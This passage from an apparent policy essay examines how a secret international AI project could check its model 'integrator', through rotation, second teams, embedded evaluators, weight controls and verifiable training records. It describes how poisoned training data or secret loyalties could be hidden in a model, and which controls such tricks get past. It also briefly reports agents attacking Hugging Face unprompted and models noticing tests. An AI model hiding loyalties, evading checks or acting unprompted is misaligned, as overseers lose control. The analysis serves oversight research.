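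The interim agreements provided for talks on a permanent organization after five years. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle, Miller and colleagues, 1968) set out the positions for the US State Department. European countries wanted a rule that no single country, and no two or three of the largest together, could block or force a decision. Canada wanted an assembly of all members to appoint the manager for renewable terms. France suggested splitting the job, with Comsat doing the technical work and an international secretariat in charge of policy and money. The American officials expected to lose their veto and advised giving it up only for something of similar value, such as a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for a set number of years.

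The first American chairman hoped to finish the talks in one meeting, but they took 27 months, according to Abbott Washburn, who led the US delegation for most of that time (Seavey 1985, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*). Other delegations wanted an international staff to take over faster than Comsat would accept. The final agreement limited each member to 40 percent of the votes and had Comsat manage the satellites under contract for six more years. Washburn had the impression that Comsat's chairman took this as a personal defeat.

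The permanent agreement came into force in February 1973. Its transition rules, in *Article XII* of JAXA's space law collection, gave Intelsat a Secretary General who could observe major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise Comsat. Comsat continued to place all the satellite contracts, arrange launches and plan operations, according to COMSAT (1974). Intelsat's board had to study permanent arrangements, using reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world. A Director General had to take office by the end of 1976, with authority over Comsat for the rest of its contract.

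Comsat's contract ended on December 31, 1978, fourteen years after the interim agreements and nearly ten after the talks began. COMSAT's *Satellite Pathways* (1979) reported that during that year Intelsat took full ownership and control of the two centers that ran the satellites, and that its own staff took over most of the work. Comsat kept two technical service contracts, a laboratory contract and a 25.1 percent investment share. It was still the official US participant in the 1990s, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Some of its people moved to Intelsat. Pelton joined the executive staff, and Richard Colino, who had been on Comsat's team at the talks, was Director General by 1985.

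This worked as a remedy for entrenched power. The members removed a manager that had once held a veto, and the network kept growing, with 36 new ground antennas in 1978 alone. It probably helped that the treaty fixed an end date, so nobody had to argue for the change again each year. The new Director General also had two years to supervise the old manager before replacing it, which probably helped too.

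But Comsat's engineers kept everything they had learned, and Intelsat went on paying for some of that knowledge. Intelsat's members could accept this because they wanted satellite communications to spread. The members of a secret AI project could not accept it as easily. Control of satellites is also easier to transfer, since whoever runs the control centers commands them, whereas a departing AI integrator could keep a copy of the weights.

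Some people already want to copy Intelsat for AI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents it as proof that countries can build a strategically important technology together, to the benefit of both the United States and its allies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on it for a design meant partly to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The slow handover is a problem for that purpose because leading AI developers now release several models a year, so an AI counterpart of Comsat could build many generations of models before a six-year contract ran out.

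### Fixed terms and repeated competitions

DARPA rotates people much faster. Its programme managers usually serve for three to five years, which brings in new ideas and keeps anyone from gaining permanent control of an area. But the turnover also erodes institutional memory. The official who canceled System F6, for example, could not explain why it had no integrator. DARPA's managers also mostly choose and supervise contractors, so the architectural knowledge stays with the contractors when a manager is replaced.

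Company auditors are a closer comparison in one respect, because they see a client's confidential records and might grow too friendly with its managers. US law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit hand over after five years, but the audit firm can stay. The European Union generally requires a new firm after ten years, with some extensions. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Research there found that new auditors worked longer hours in their first year, and that the quality of the audited accounts was lower in the first few years after a change than later. Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. If auditors need a few years to understand a company's books, a new AI integrator would probably also be weakest just after taking over, and it would have to build the system as well as inspect it.

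A government could instead put the integrator's contract up for competition every few years. Washington Technology's *Troubled waters* reported that Valerie Bailey Grasso of the Congressional Research Service suggested this in 2007 for lead systems integrators, the contractors that assemble large US government systems. Her suggestion was a proposal for better performance rather than a finding from experience. An incumbent that has to bid again has some reason to keep its prices down and its records in order. But a rival cannot make a serious offer to assemble a frontier model without learning a good deal about the current one, and the losing bidders would keep that information. If the government told rivals little, the incumbent would nearly always win.

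### What rotation does to the risk of a leak

The main objection to rotation is that people who leave still know what they learned. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose a project lasts six years and needs ten people who understand how the whole system fits together. If the same ten stay throughout, they accumulate 10 × 6 = 60 person-years in which somebody could give the secret away. Now suppose the project replaces all ten every two years. The first group learns the secret at the start and knows it for six years, although it works on the project for only two. The second group knows it for four years and the third for two:

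10 × 6 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 2 = 120 person-years

Suppose also that each person has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in any year, independently of everyone else. Over N person-years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^N.

| Length of term | People who learn the whole | Person-years | Chance of a leak in six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 10 | 60 | 26% |
| Three years | 20 | 90 | 36% |
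| Two years | 30 | 120 | 45% |
| One year | 60 | 210 | 65% |

The gap widens after the project ends, because rotation leaves thirty people who know the secret instead of ten. Four years later, the chance that someone has leaked it would be 39 percent with a permanent team and 70 percent with two-year terms.

The 0.5 percent is a guess, and the real rate would vary a lot between people, but the comparison depends on it less than one might expect. With two-year terms, the yearly chance for each person would have to fall by half just to match the permanent team. This could happen if foreign intelligence services needed several years to recruit someone, or if people grew careless or resentful in long postings. But a two-year term would not have stopped two of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs was already working for the Soviet Union when he arrived, and Theodore Hall approached Soviet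 agents within his first year.

Knowledge also goes out of date, which makes rotation look somewhat better. If what people know becomes worthless two years after they leave, the first group counts for four years instead of six and the total falls to 100 person-years, or a 39 percent chance of a leak. Even if it became worthless on the day they left, the total would only fall to 60, so in this model rotation can at best match the permanent team.

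The calculation applies to architectural knowledge, which people keep after they leave, but not to the weights. A project can cancel someone's access to the weights on their last day, so the weights' exposure stays at 60 person-years however long each term is, as long as nobody took a copy while still employed.

Rotation more clearly helps with the problem of authority. An integrator who must soon hand the records to a stranger has less room to hide favors or shoddy work, and cannot easily become indispensable. But a term limit only restrains abuses that take longer than the term. The K2-Horizon team finished all its post-training in 13.3 days, so an integrator with a two-year term would have plenty of time to install a secret loyalty in a model. The successor might find it if the project had kept full records and the successor knew where to look.

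### Rotating only part of the job

One reply to the objection is to rotate authority but not access. The same ten people would know the whole system for six years, which keeps the exposure at 60 person-years, but they would take turns approving the data mix, starting training runs and signing off on the finished model. Nobody would approve two major runs in a row, and each approver would begin by checking the last one's decisions. This avoids most of the extra risk of leaks and still prevents one person from becoming the permanent decision-maker.

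The weakness is that ten people who work together for six years may protect one another. An approver has a reason to go easy on one run if a colleague will review the next. The project could bring in approvers from outside the group, but they would need enough access to ask useful questions. Intelsat's Secretary General had a right to information from Comsat but could not give it orders. An outside approver in that position would mostly sign whatever the permanent staff prepared. An approver who could stop a run and demand an explanation would have real authority, but would gradually learn how the system worked. Outside approvers would then add to the exposure, though one at a time rather than ten.

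Another reply is to rotate people among the parts of the project but never into the integrator's team, which would stay small and separate. In the five-performer project, an engineer might spend two years on data, two on evaluation and two on post-training. Each newcomer to a job would see the previous person's work for the first time, which could expose sabotage or a hidden favor to one supplier.

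The engineers would collect knowledge of the components as they moved, much as a participant in a divided model can collect its pieces by leaving and rejoining. Suppose each engineer works on three of the five parts, and every combination is equally likely. Of the ten possible combinations, three include both of the parts a given engineer hasn't worked on, so 30 percent of randomly chosen pairs would together have worked on all five. Without movement, covering all five parts would take five people. If each engineer were limited to two parts, the minimum needed would rise from two people to three.

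This is less alarming if Henderson and Clark are right that knowing the parts is different from knowing how they fit together. A pair of engineers with experience of every part would still lack much of what the integrator had learned by combining the parts. But someone who has worked in both data and post-training will have noticed a few connections between them. The method also does not reduce the integrator's power, so it suits projects where dishonest performers are a greater concern than the integrator.

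### Two weapons laboratories

Duplication keeps the first integrator and adds a second. The United States did this with nuclear weapons design. Los Alamos was the country's only design laboratory until 1952, when the government established a second at Livermore, California, to provide competition, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015).

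Livermore began modestly, mainly by building instruments to measure Los Alamos's thermonuclear tests. Under Herbert York, a 32-year-old physicist, it soon became a design laboratory itself. The usual story of its founding, which historians consider partisan and incomplete, is that Edward Teller and his Air Force allies wanted a new laboratory for the hydrogen bomb, while Oppenheimer and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to protect Los Alamos.

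Both laboratories could now design a complete weapon, so each had people able to judge the other's designs. During the Cold War these reviews were fairly informal, and a test explosion could settle many disagreements. In its account of the rivalry, Los Alamos National Laboratory says review by the other laboratory mattered more after the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and it credits both competition and collaboration with producing better ideas. Both laboratories have an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, because people who have never designed a bomb would struggle to judge a design that nobody can test.

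The National Academies found that reviews had become more formal since the Cold War, while chances to compete on designs had become rarer. They also found that the laboratories' many reviews still drew mostly on their own staff, as they had during the Cold War. A second expert institution will not necessarily examine the first one's work, so an AI project would need a rule about which decisions must go to the other integrator. Reviewers also need design work of their own to keep their skills. The aircraft engine makers that handed their gearboxes to suppliers lost the ability to integrate them, and a reserve AI integrator that only read reports would probably decline in the same way.

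The laboratories offer much weaker evidence about misuse. The government founded Livermore to get better weapons, and the University of California ran both laboratories for decades. Their scientists competed hard over designs, but both laboratories worked for the same government, which decided what to do with the weapons. A second laboratory also didn't make secrets easier to keep, because it created another place where a spy could learn how a whole weapon worked.

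### A second integrator for AI

A full second integrator would assemble its own models from the same performers' deliveries. In the illustrative calculation, two permanent teams of ten accumulate 120 person-years in six years, the same as one team with two-year terms, and the chance of a leak is again 45 percent. Twenty people would know the whole at the end instead of thirty. For roughly the same risk, the project would get a permanent critic and a replacement ready to start, whereas rotation would repeatedly bring in beginners. The project would also have to guard a second complete set of weights and pay for a second expensive training run.

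A small review team would require much less labor. Three people who followed the first integrator's work for six years would bring the total to 78 person-years and the chance of a leak to 32 percent. They could examine the training data, read the programs that reward the model's behavior, and retrain a small version from the recorded recipe to see whether it turned out as expected. But they could not take over the project at short notice, so the first integrator would still be hard to dismiss.

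AI models are easier to test than nuclear weapons, because testers can run a model millions of times and no treaty forbids it. Frequent tests may be more useful than a rival's opinion for judging whether a model writes good software. Detecting a secret loyalty is closer to the problem the weapons laboratories have had since 1992, because no practical set of tests can rule one out and someone has to judge the design instead. Forethought's concern that a single project could hide such loyalties more easily is therefore a good argument for a second team of experts, provided that the first integrator does not choose them.

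The protection a second integrator provides depends on who employs the two teams. If both report to the same minister, each can catch the other acting without orders, but the minister can give both the same improper order. Two integrators under different governments would be harder to corrupt together, but each government would then have a complete model within reach, and the project would have to trust both not to take it.

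## The view that one integrator should stay, under supervision

Adding a second integrator creates a second complete model to guard, and rotation increases the number of people who know the whole system. A government could avoid both problems by keeping one integrator, letting it hold everything it needs, and paying other people to supervise it.

Keeping one permanent team lets the people who understand how the parts interact talk freely to one another, as Oppenheimer's staff could at Los Alamos. Safety researchers can examine the whole model, which is hard when five organizations each hold some of its layers. The government also knows whom to ask when something goes wrong.

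Several current proposals for supervising AI developers take this form, though they are meant for ordinary companies rather than divided projects. They leave the developer whole and add rules, record-keeping and outside oversight. Supervision is difficult because supervisors need enough knowledge to notice a problem and enough power to act on it.

### Controls on the integrator's staff

Two-person control comes from the handling of nuclear weapons, where each person must be able to recognize a wrong or unauthorized act by the other. For model weights, the storage system would block one engineer's request to copy the file until a second engineer approved it. If one employee in a hundred were willing to steal, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be willing only once in ten thousand.

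Real pairs are less safe than that, because a thief can choose the partner or invent a plausible reason for the copy. People who approve dozens of requests a day also stop reading them. In the five-performer project, the second person could come from the evaluation performer, so the two would not share a boss. But an outside approver would have to understand why the integrator wanted the copy for the approval to be a useful check.

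Limits on outgoing data work even if both people are dishonest. If the network let only one gigabyte a day leave for unapproved destinations, a thief would need just over two years to send all 758 gigabytes of the K2-Horizon flagship's weights, or about six months if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size. But the integrator will sometimes have good reasons to move a whole model, and whoever grants those exceptions can also grant a bad one. The limit also doesn't stop someone from leaking an idea that can be explained in ten minutes.

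A board that approves training runs, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, limits the integrator's authority but does not protect against theft. It would be much more effective if the compute performer refused to start any large job without the board's signature, because the integrator could not then bypass the board.

| Control | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person control | One employee copying or changing weights alone | Two colluding employees, or an approver who doesn't look |
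| Access logs | Unusual copying, usually afterwards | Anyone able to edit the logs |
| Limits on outgoing data | Bulk theft over the network | Stolen disks, remembered ideas, approved transfers |
| Board approval of training runs | A large run with an unacceptable purpose | A harmful change inside an approved run |
| Separate auditors | Missing records and broken rules | Bad judgment that follows the rules |
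| Evaluators inside the laboratory | Risky practices, and public claims that don't match internal evidence | Whatever staff never show them |

AI companies have described some of these controls. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to weights and had begun to restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. But the security standard it was meeting did not guarantee protection against sophisticated insiders, which an integrator's staff would be. OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to storage containing weights needed approval from several people, and that its research network could send data only to a fixed list of destinations. OpenAI's board also has a safety committee that can delay a model's release, which is useful, but someone could steal the model or use it internally long before then.

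### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, includes these embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation.

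The argument for placing evaluators inside the integrator is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before its release, and that safety depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models can also notice that someone is testing them. Apollo gives the example of a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, well before the stage at which outsiders usually test. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing applies strongly to an integrator, which makes its most important choices before there is a finished model to test.

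Anthropic has started this kind of supervision with a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for the team and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. It also says that companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is a weaker commitment than giving them employee-like access. The METR team has six people, with company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»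 з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

The first results came in November, from a METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent the equivalent of two and a half full-time people's work over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

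Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report let METR check the company's claims in a way that readers of the public version could not. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

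However, the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A secret government project would remove even more. Its evaluators would need to report to somebody with the right clearance, preferably not appointed by the integrator's managers.

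Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR shares a research center with employees of AI companies, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. The first complaint is partly about appearances, since the few people who can judge a frontier model tend to know one another. METR is also funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy for its assessments. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more broadly whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

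Legal authority would help, but banking shows that it has limits. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not fully grasped how weak the bank was and had not pushed hard enough on the problems they did find. So an AI project should probably decide in advance which findings will automatically stop a run.

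The evaluators could also leak information. In the calculation with invented numbers, six evaluators who stayed for all six years would raise the chance of a leak from 26 percent with the permanent team alone to 38 percent. That is a substantial increase, although 38 percent is still lower than the 45 percent for a full second integrator.

### Future Combat Systems

METR's team consists of specialists in frontier models, but a government overseer may know far less than the integrator it is supposed to check. The US Army knew far less than Boeing when it hired the company in 2003 as lead systems integrator for Future Combat Systems. Besides assembling the parts, Boeing was to help define the system and choose its suppliers. It brought in Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to assist.

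The programme was meant to replace most of the Army's combat equipment with new vehicles and other systems connected by a single network. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) counts 14 major systems, at least 46 critical technologies, about 100 network interfaces and an estimated 63 million lines of software. The Army planned to develop all of it in about five and a half years, less time than a single weapon usually takes. By 2007, estimates of the total cost ranged from $163 billion to over $200 billion.

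Army leaders did not think their own organization could manage this. Infantry, armor, artillery and aviation had traditionally each developed their own equipment, with little attention to whether it would work with the other branches' equipment. The Army had few people who understood large networks, and the Defense Department's civilian workforce had shrunk by 38 percent between 1989 and 2002. A contractor could work across the branches and hire software engineers. An organization with these weaknesses has good reason to hire an integrator but will probably have trouble supervising one.

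The staffing figures show how uneven the relationship was. On the team developing the network, the integrator had 28 representatives for every one from the Army. On the ground vehicles team, where the Army had more experience, the ratio was still about 15 to one. These figures understate the imbalance, because they count other contractors who worked in the Army's programme office as Army representatives.

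GAO's main concern was how close the Army was to Boeing. The Army wanted a partner and made many decisions jointly with Boeing, which made it easier to change direction. When the vehicles turned out to need more armor, the two worked through the problem together, and the Army raised the weight limit from 24 tons to as much as 29. The vehicles would now need a larger transport aircraft, the C-17 instead of the C-130. That may well have been the right decision, since the vehicles had to protect their crews. But the Army would find it awkward to criticize decisions it had helped make. Boeing also helped lead the organization that tested the system, and members of the Army's test community worried that they could not test it independently enough.

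The Army began with a sensible plan for competition. Prime contractors usually bring their own suppliers, so the Army told Boeing to hold competitions for the next tier and kept a veto over the results. It also hoped that an integrator with no guarantee of production work would concentrate on development. But the Army let Boeing itself write the software that would connect every system. Boeing, as integrator, also ran the competition for the software that soldiers would see on their screens, and a separate Boeing unit won it. A later contract banned Boeing and SAIC from competing for any more subcontracts, but Boeing kept the work it already had. An AI integrator that wrote the training software every other performer depended on would have a similar advantage.

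The Army then planned to give Boeing early production work too. GAO had warned in 2007 that a continuing role could make the integrator indispensable. In 2008 a GAO official told Congress that the Army had given up a key point of leverage, the choice of who would build the equipment.

Boeing's fees depended more on effort than on results. The development contract was worth $17.5 billion, including up to about $2.3 billion in fees. By the critical design review planned for 2011, the Army would have paid more than 80 percent of the contract's costs, and Boeing would have had the chance to earn more than 80 percent of its fee. Most cost growth in weapons programmes comes after that review. The Army replied, reasonably, that it wanted to reward good work early, and research contracts often pay for best efforts because nobody can promise a discovery. But Boeing could collect most of its fee before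 anyone knew whether the whole system worked. A government paying an AI integrator could hold back more of the fee until after independent tests of the finished model.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense was less close to Boeing than the Army was and could have acted as a check, but it mostly accepted the Army's plans. It let the Army use its own cost estimates in budget requests, even though the Office's independent estimates were much higher. The Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendations but disputed that the relationship was unusual for a major programme.

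Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the vehicles. He doubted that their design reflected what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also objected to the contract's fees, which he thought gave the government little leverage over costs. The department canceled the programme that June, after the Army had spent some $18 billion, and told the Army to split what remained into separate programmes, with no lead systems integrator. Boeing's role does not explain all of this, since most of the critical technologies were immature at the start and the schedule was unrealistic whoever managed it. But better supervision might have revealed these problems sooner and at lower cost.

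### Deepwater and the law that followed

The Coast Guard made a similar choice in 2002 for Deepwater, a programme to replace or modernize its ageing ships and aircraft, along with the communications that connect them. It hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, because it had never managed anything so large and lacked the staff to do so. The estimated cost rose from an initial $17 billion to $24 billion after the Coast Guard took on more security work following the attacks of September 11, 2001.

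The integrator's two owners also made ships and electronics, so they could choose themselves as suppliers. GAO reported in 2004 that the Coast Guard had no good way to know whether the integrator was using enough competition to control costs. The Coast Guard had also given the integrator a rating of 87 percent for its first year and paid it $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million award fee, despite documented problems with schedule, performance and cost.

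The most visible failure was a plan to lengthen 110-foot patrol boats to 123 feet. The hulls of the first eight buckled, and the Coast Guard withdrew them from service in November 2006. Some early warnings about the boats' electronics came from Michael DeKort, a Lockheed Martin engineer, who reported the problems to his managers, then to government investigators, and in August 2006 in a YouTube video. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security later confirmed part of his complaint. DeKort knew his own component well, which in this case was more useful than a general view of the programme. A divided AI project should therefore give the performers' engineers a protected way to report problems directly to the overseer.

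Critics also accused the integrator of certifying its own work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2010), a Northrop Grumman executive denied this, except for some foreign contracts. The same report describes how the government could lose track of costs and test results because its contract was with the integrator, not the subcontractors. Most senior military officers also changed jobs every three years, which widened the gap between what the government knew and what the integrator knew.

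In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would gradually take over as integrator. It kept buying many of the same ships under its own management, which it could do because shipyards could still build for a different manager. GAO reported in 2008 that oversight had improved, though the outcome was still uncertain.

Congress had already begun to restrict the role. A 2006 law barred lead systems integrators on major defense systems from having a direct financial interest in building any of the parts, with some exceptions. The Air Force had imposed a similar rule on Ramo-Wooldridge in 1954. A 2008 law went further. Since October 2010, it has barred the Pentagon from awarding a new contract for this work on a major system to any company that was not already doing it on that system in January 2008. A separate act, passed in October 2010, prohibited the Coast Guard from using private lead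 systems integrators, again with some exceptions.

These laws would not stop every AI project from repeating the arrangement. They cover the Defense Department and the Coast Guard, so an integrator hired by the Department of Energy would fall outside them. They also apply to companies that perform particular functions under contract, but a company can reach much the same position by selling a product that everyone else has to connect to.

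### Maven and Palantir

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to identify objects in drone video with AI. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a software company, now supplies the Maven Smart System, which shows commanders imagery, sensor data and other information in one place. Palantir's software brings together other suppliers' data and models, though the company is not formally a lead systems integrator.

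Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the military's top operational headquarters. At the same time, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced an approach called Open DAGIR to avoid depending on one supplier. Under it, the government would own its data, companies would keep their intellectual property, and other developers could connect their applications to the same infrastructure.

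Maven has since grown quickly. More than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced six to ten older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In August, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) described a memo that orders agencies to find uses for Palantir's software without giving the justifications the law requires for skipping competition.

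Some of this growth may simply mean that the software is good, and users benefit when one working system replaces several clumsy ones. But owning its data is not enough to make leaving easy for the Pentagon. If it took its files to another company, it would still have to retrain 100,000 people, rebuild the connections to other systems and restore functions that the older systems used to perform. Open interfaces help a competitor add an application much more than they help it replace the underlying platform.

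Even a supplier of one component can be hard to remove after integration. In February 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited reports that the department was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. A supplier with its own rules may also limit misuse by refusing a government's request, but after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon made deals with other companies that appear to give it more control.

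### Training records that outsiders can check

The Army and the Coast Guard relied heavily on their integrators to tell them how the work was going. An AI integrator could instead keep a record of training that someone who knows less than the integrator could verify.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) described the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning*. While training a model, the developer regularly saves its weights and records the data used between saves. An inspector loads one save, repeats the training that followed using the recorded data, and compares the result with the next save. If the record gives a weight as 4.00 and the data produces a correction of −0.25, the next value should be 3.75. The inspector doesn't need to know why the integrator chose that data or how to design a better run.

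Repeating only a sample saves most of the computation. Suppose the record has 1,000 stretches and the integrator has faked a fraction f of them. An inspector who repeats m stretches chosen at random will find at least one fake with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)^m

With m = 20, the inspection uses about 2 percent of the original training computation. If the integrator faked a tenth of the record, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If it faked a single stretch, the chance is 2 percent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to expose a largely invented record than one small change.

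The inspector also has to allow for rounding. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so an honest repetition rarely gives exactly the same weights. A dishonest developer can use that tolerance to pass off a false record. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the original paper, conceded this. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reproduced training exactly on different types of NVIDIA chip by training at higher precision and recording how to round borderline numbers. The larger of the two models tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, about one three-thousandth the size of the K2-Horizon flagship.

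Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed checks that need less computation to test whether a model was trained on the data in its record. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. An inspector can therefore test each saved model on the passages it was supposedly trained on most recently. If the advantage is missing, the integrator may have listed data it never used. The developer also has to commit to a random seed before training, so that it can't choose the order of the data to suit itself. These checks caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research, again on fairly small language models.

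A few hundred extra documents would be much harder to notice. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is far easier than installing a lasting loyalty to a particular person. Still, an integrator could list such documents openly among millions of others, and every repeated stretch of training would match the record. The record would prove that the integrator trained on this data, but somebody would still have to recognize what the data was for, and the overseer may not know enough to do so.

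An integrator can use cryptography to prove that each training step was correct without revealing the data or the weights. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Checking the proof took about a tenth of a second, which would suit an overseer with few resources. But producing it took 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million weights, and the K2-Horizon flagship has nearly 38,000 times as many.

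Hardware attestation is more practical at large scale. Besides identifying the program they had loaded, the chips could sign a fingerprint of the weights at regular intervals. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed such fingerprints so that inspectors could find large training runs that a developer had not declared. Even a perfect record of one run would not reveal a second run on other machines. But the signatures are only as trustworthy as the chips, and TEE.fail showed that they can be forged, so the project would need guards who answer to the overseer rather than to the compute performer.

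An inspector who repeats part of the training needs the saved weights and the data, and so, like the integrator, could leave with a complete copy. It is probably safest for the inspector to do this work inside the integrator's guarded data center, on machines the inspector controls, and to let only the result leave the building.

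## Whether the parts of an AI system can be specified before they are built

An integrator is hard to supervise mainly because it knows much more than the people checking it. It could know much less if the project specified every part exactly before work began. The performers would build to the specification, and the integrator would only join the finished parts, as a hobbyist assembles a desktop computer. But if the specification has errors that nobody notices until the parts are joined, the integrator has to understand each part well enough to find out why they don't work together.

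AI developers already depend on some very stable interfaces. Most use PyTorch, a free library of mathematical functions, and can call its functions without reading the code inside them. The disagreement is about whether equally clean interfaces could exist between the large pieces of a project, such as its data, model design, chips and post-training.

### Hiding decisions inside modules

The classic argument about how to divide a system is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compares two ways of dividing the work on a small program. The program takes lines of text and produces every rotation of each line, so "red fox runs" also gives "fox runs red" and "runs red fox". It then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

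Most programmers would divide this by processing step. One module reads the text, another makes the rotations, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the others in order. But these modules work directly on the same stored text, so their authors all need to know how the computer stores it. If somebody later packs the characters differently, every module has to change.

Parnas's alternative puts the storage inside a single module. The other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 5, and don't depend on how it finds the answer. A change to the storage format then affects only that module. Parnas called this information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the others, preferably one that is likely to change, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how it works. The purpose was convenience, but the method also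 suits secrecy, because a performer that doesn't need to know how the other modules work doesn't have to be told, and so can't leak it.

The five-performer AI project is divided largely by processing step: data preparation, pretraining, post-training and evaluation. Parnas advised against dividing work this way. He observed that such groups must design their shared formats together before they can work separately, and that the resulting system can be understood only as a whole. Both would be drawbacks in a compartmentalized project.

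Parnas's example was a small program that a good programmer could have written in a week or two. He also admitted that the second version could run much less efficiently because its modules constantly call one another, and he proposed special tools to remove the overhead. In frontier training, 10% more computation can cost tens of millions of dollars, so engineers are tempted to let the parts rely on each other's internal details.

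Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark applied the same idea to whole products. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) defines a hidden module as one whose design decisions do not affect other modules. Visible modules contain the design rules that makers of hidden modules must follow for the parts to fit together. Baldwin and Clark's main historical example was IBM's System/360 computer of the 1960s. IBM's rules for connecting disk drives and other equipment were so simple that rival companies could attach their own products without IBM's permission. Integration then took little work, and a customer could do much of it.

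But whoever writes the design rules must first find out how the parts depend on one another, so the rules move much of the architectural knowledge from the integrator to the rule-writer. This could still help an AI project, because the rule-writer could finish and leave before any weights existed.

Secrecy may also push a project toward too many parts. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) gives three engineering reasons for modular design: making complexity manageable, letting people work in parallel and allowing for an uncertain future. Hiding the whole system from its assembler is an additional aim, and it favors smaller parts than engineering might. In a simulation described in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, overly small modules led designers to cycle through designs without improving the system, while too much integration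 led them to settle too early on an inferior design.

### Do organizations resemble what they build?

In 1968 the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that organizations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. If Bob is building a part that depends on Alice's, he and Alice need to talk, and if they can't, their parts probably won't work together. Management researchers call the general version of this idea the mirroring hypothesis.

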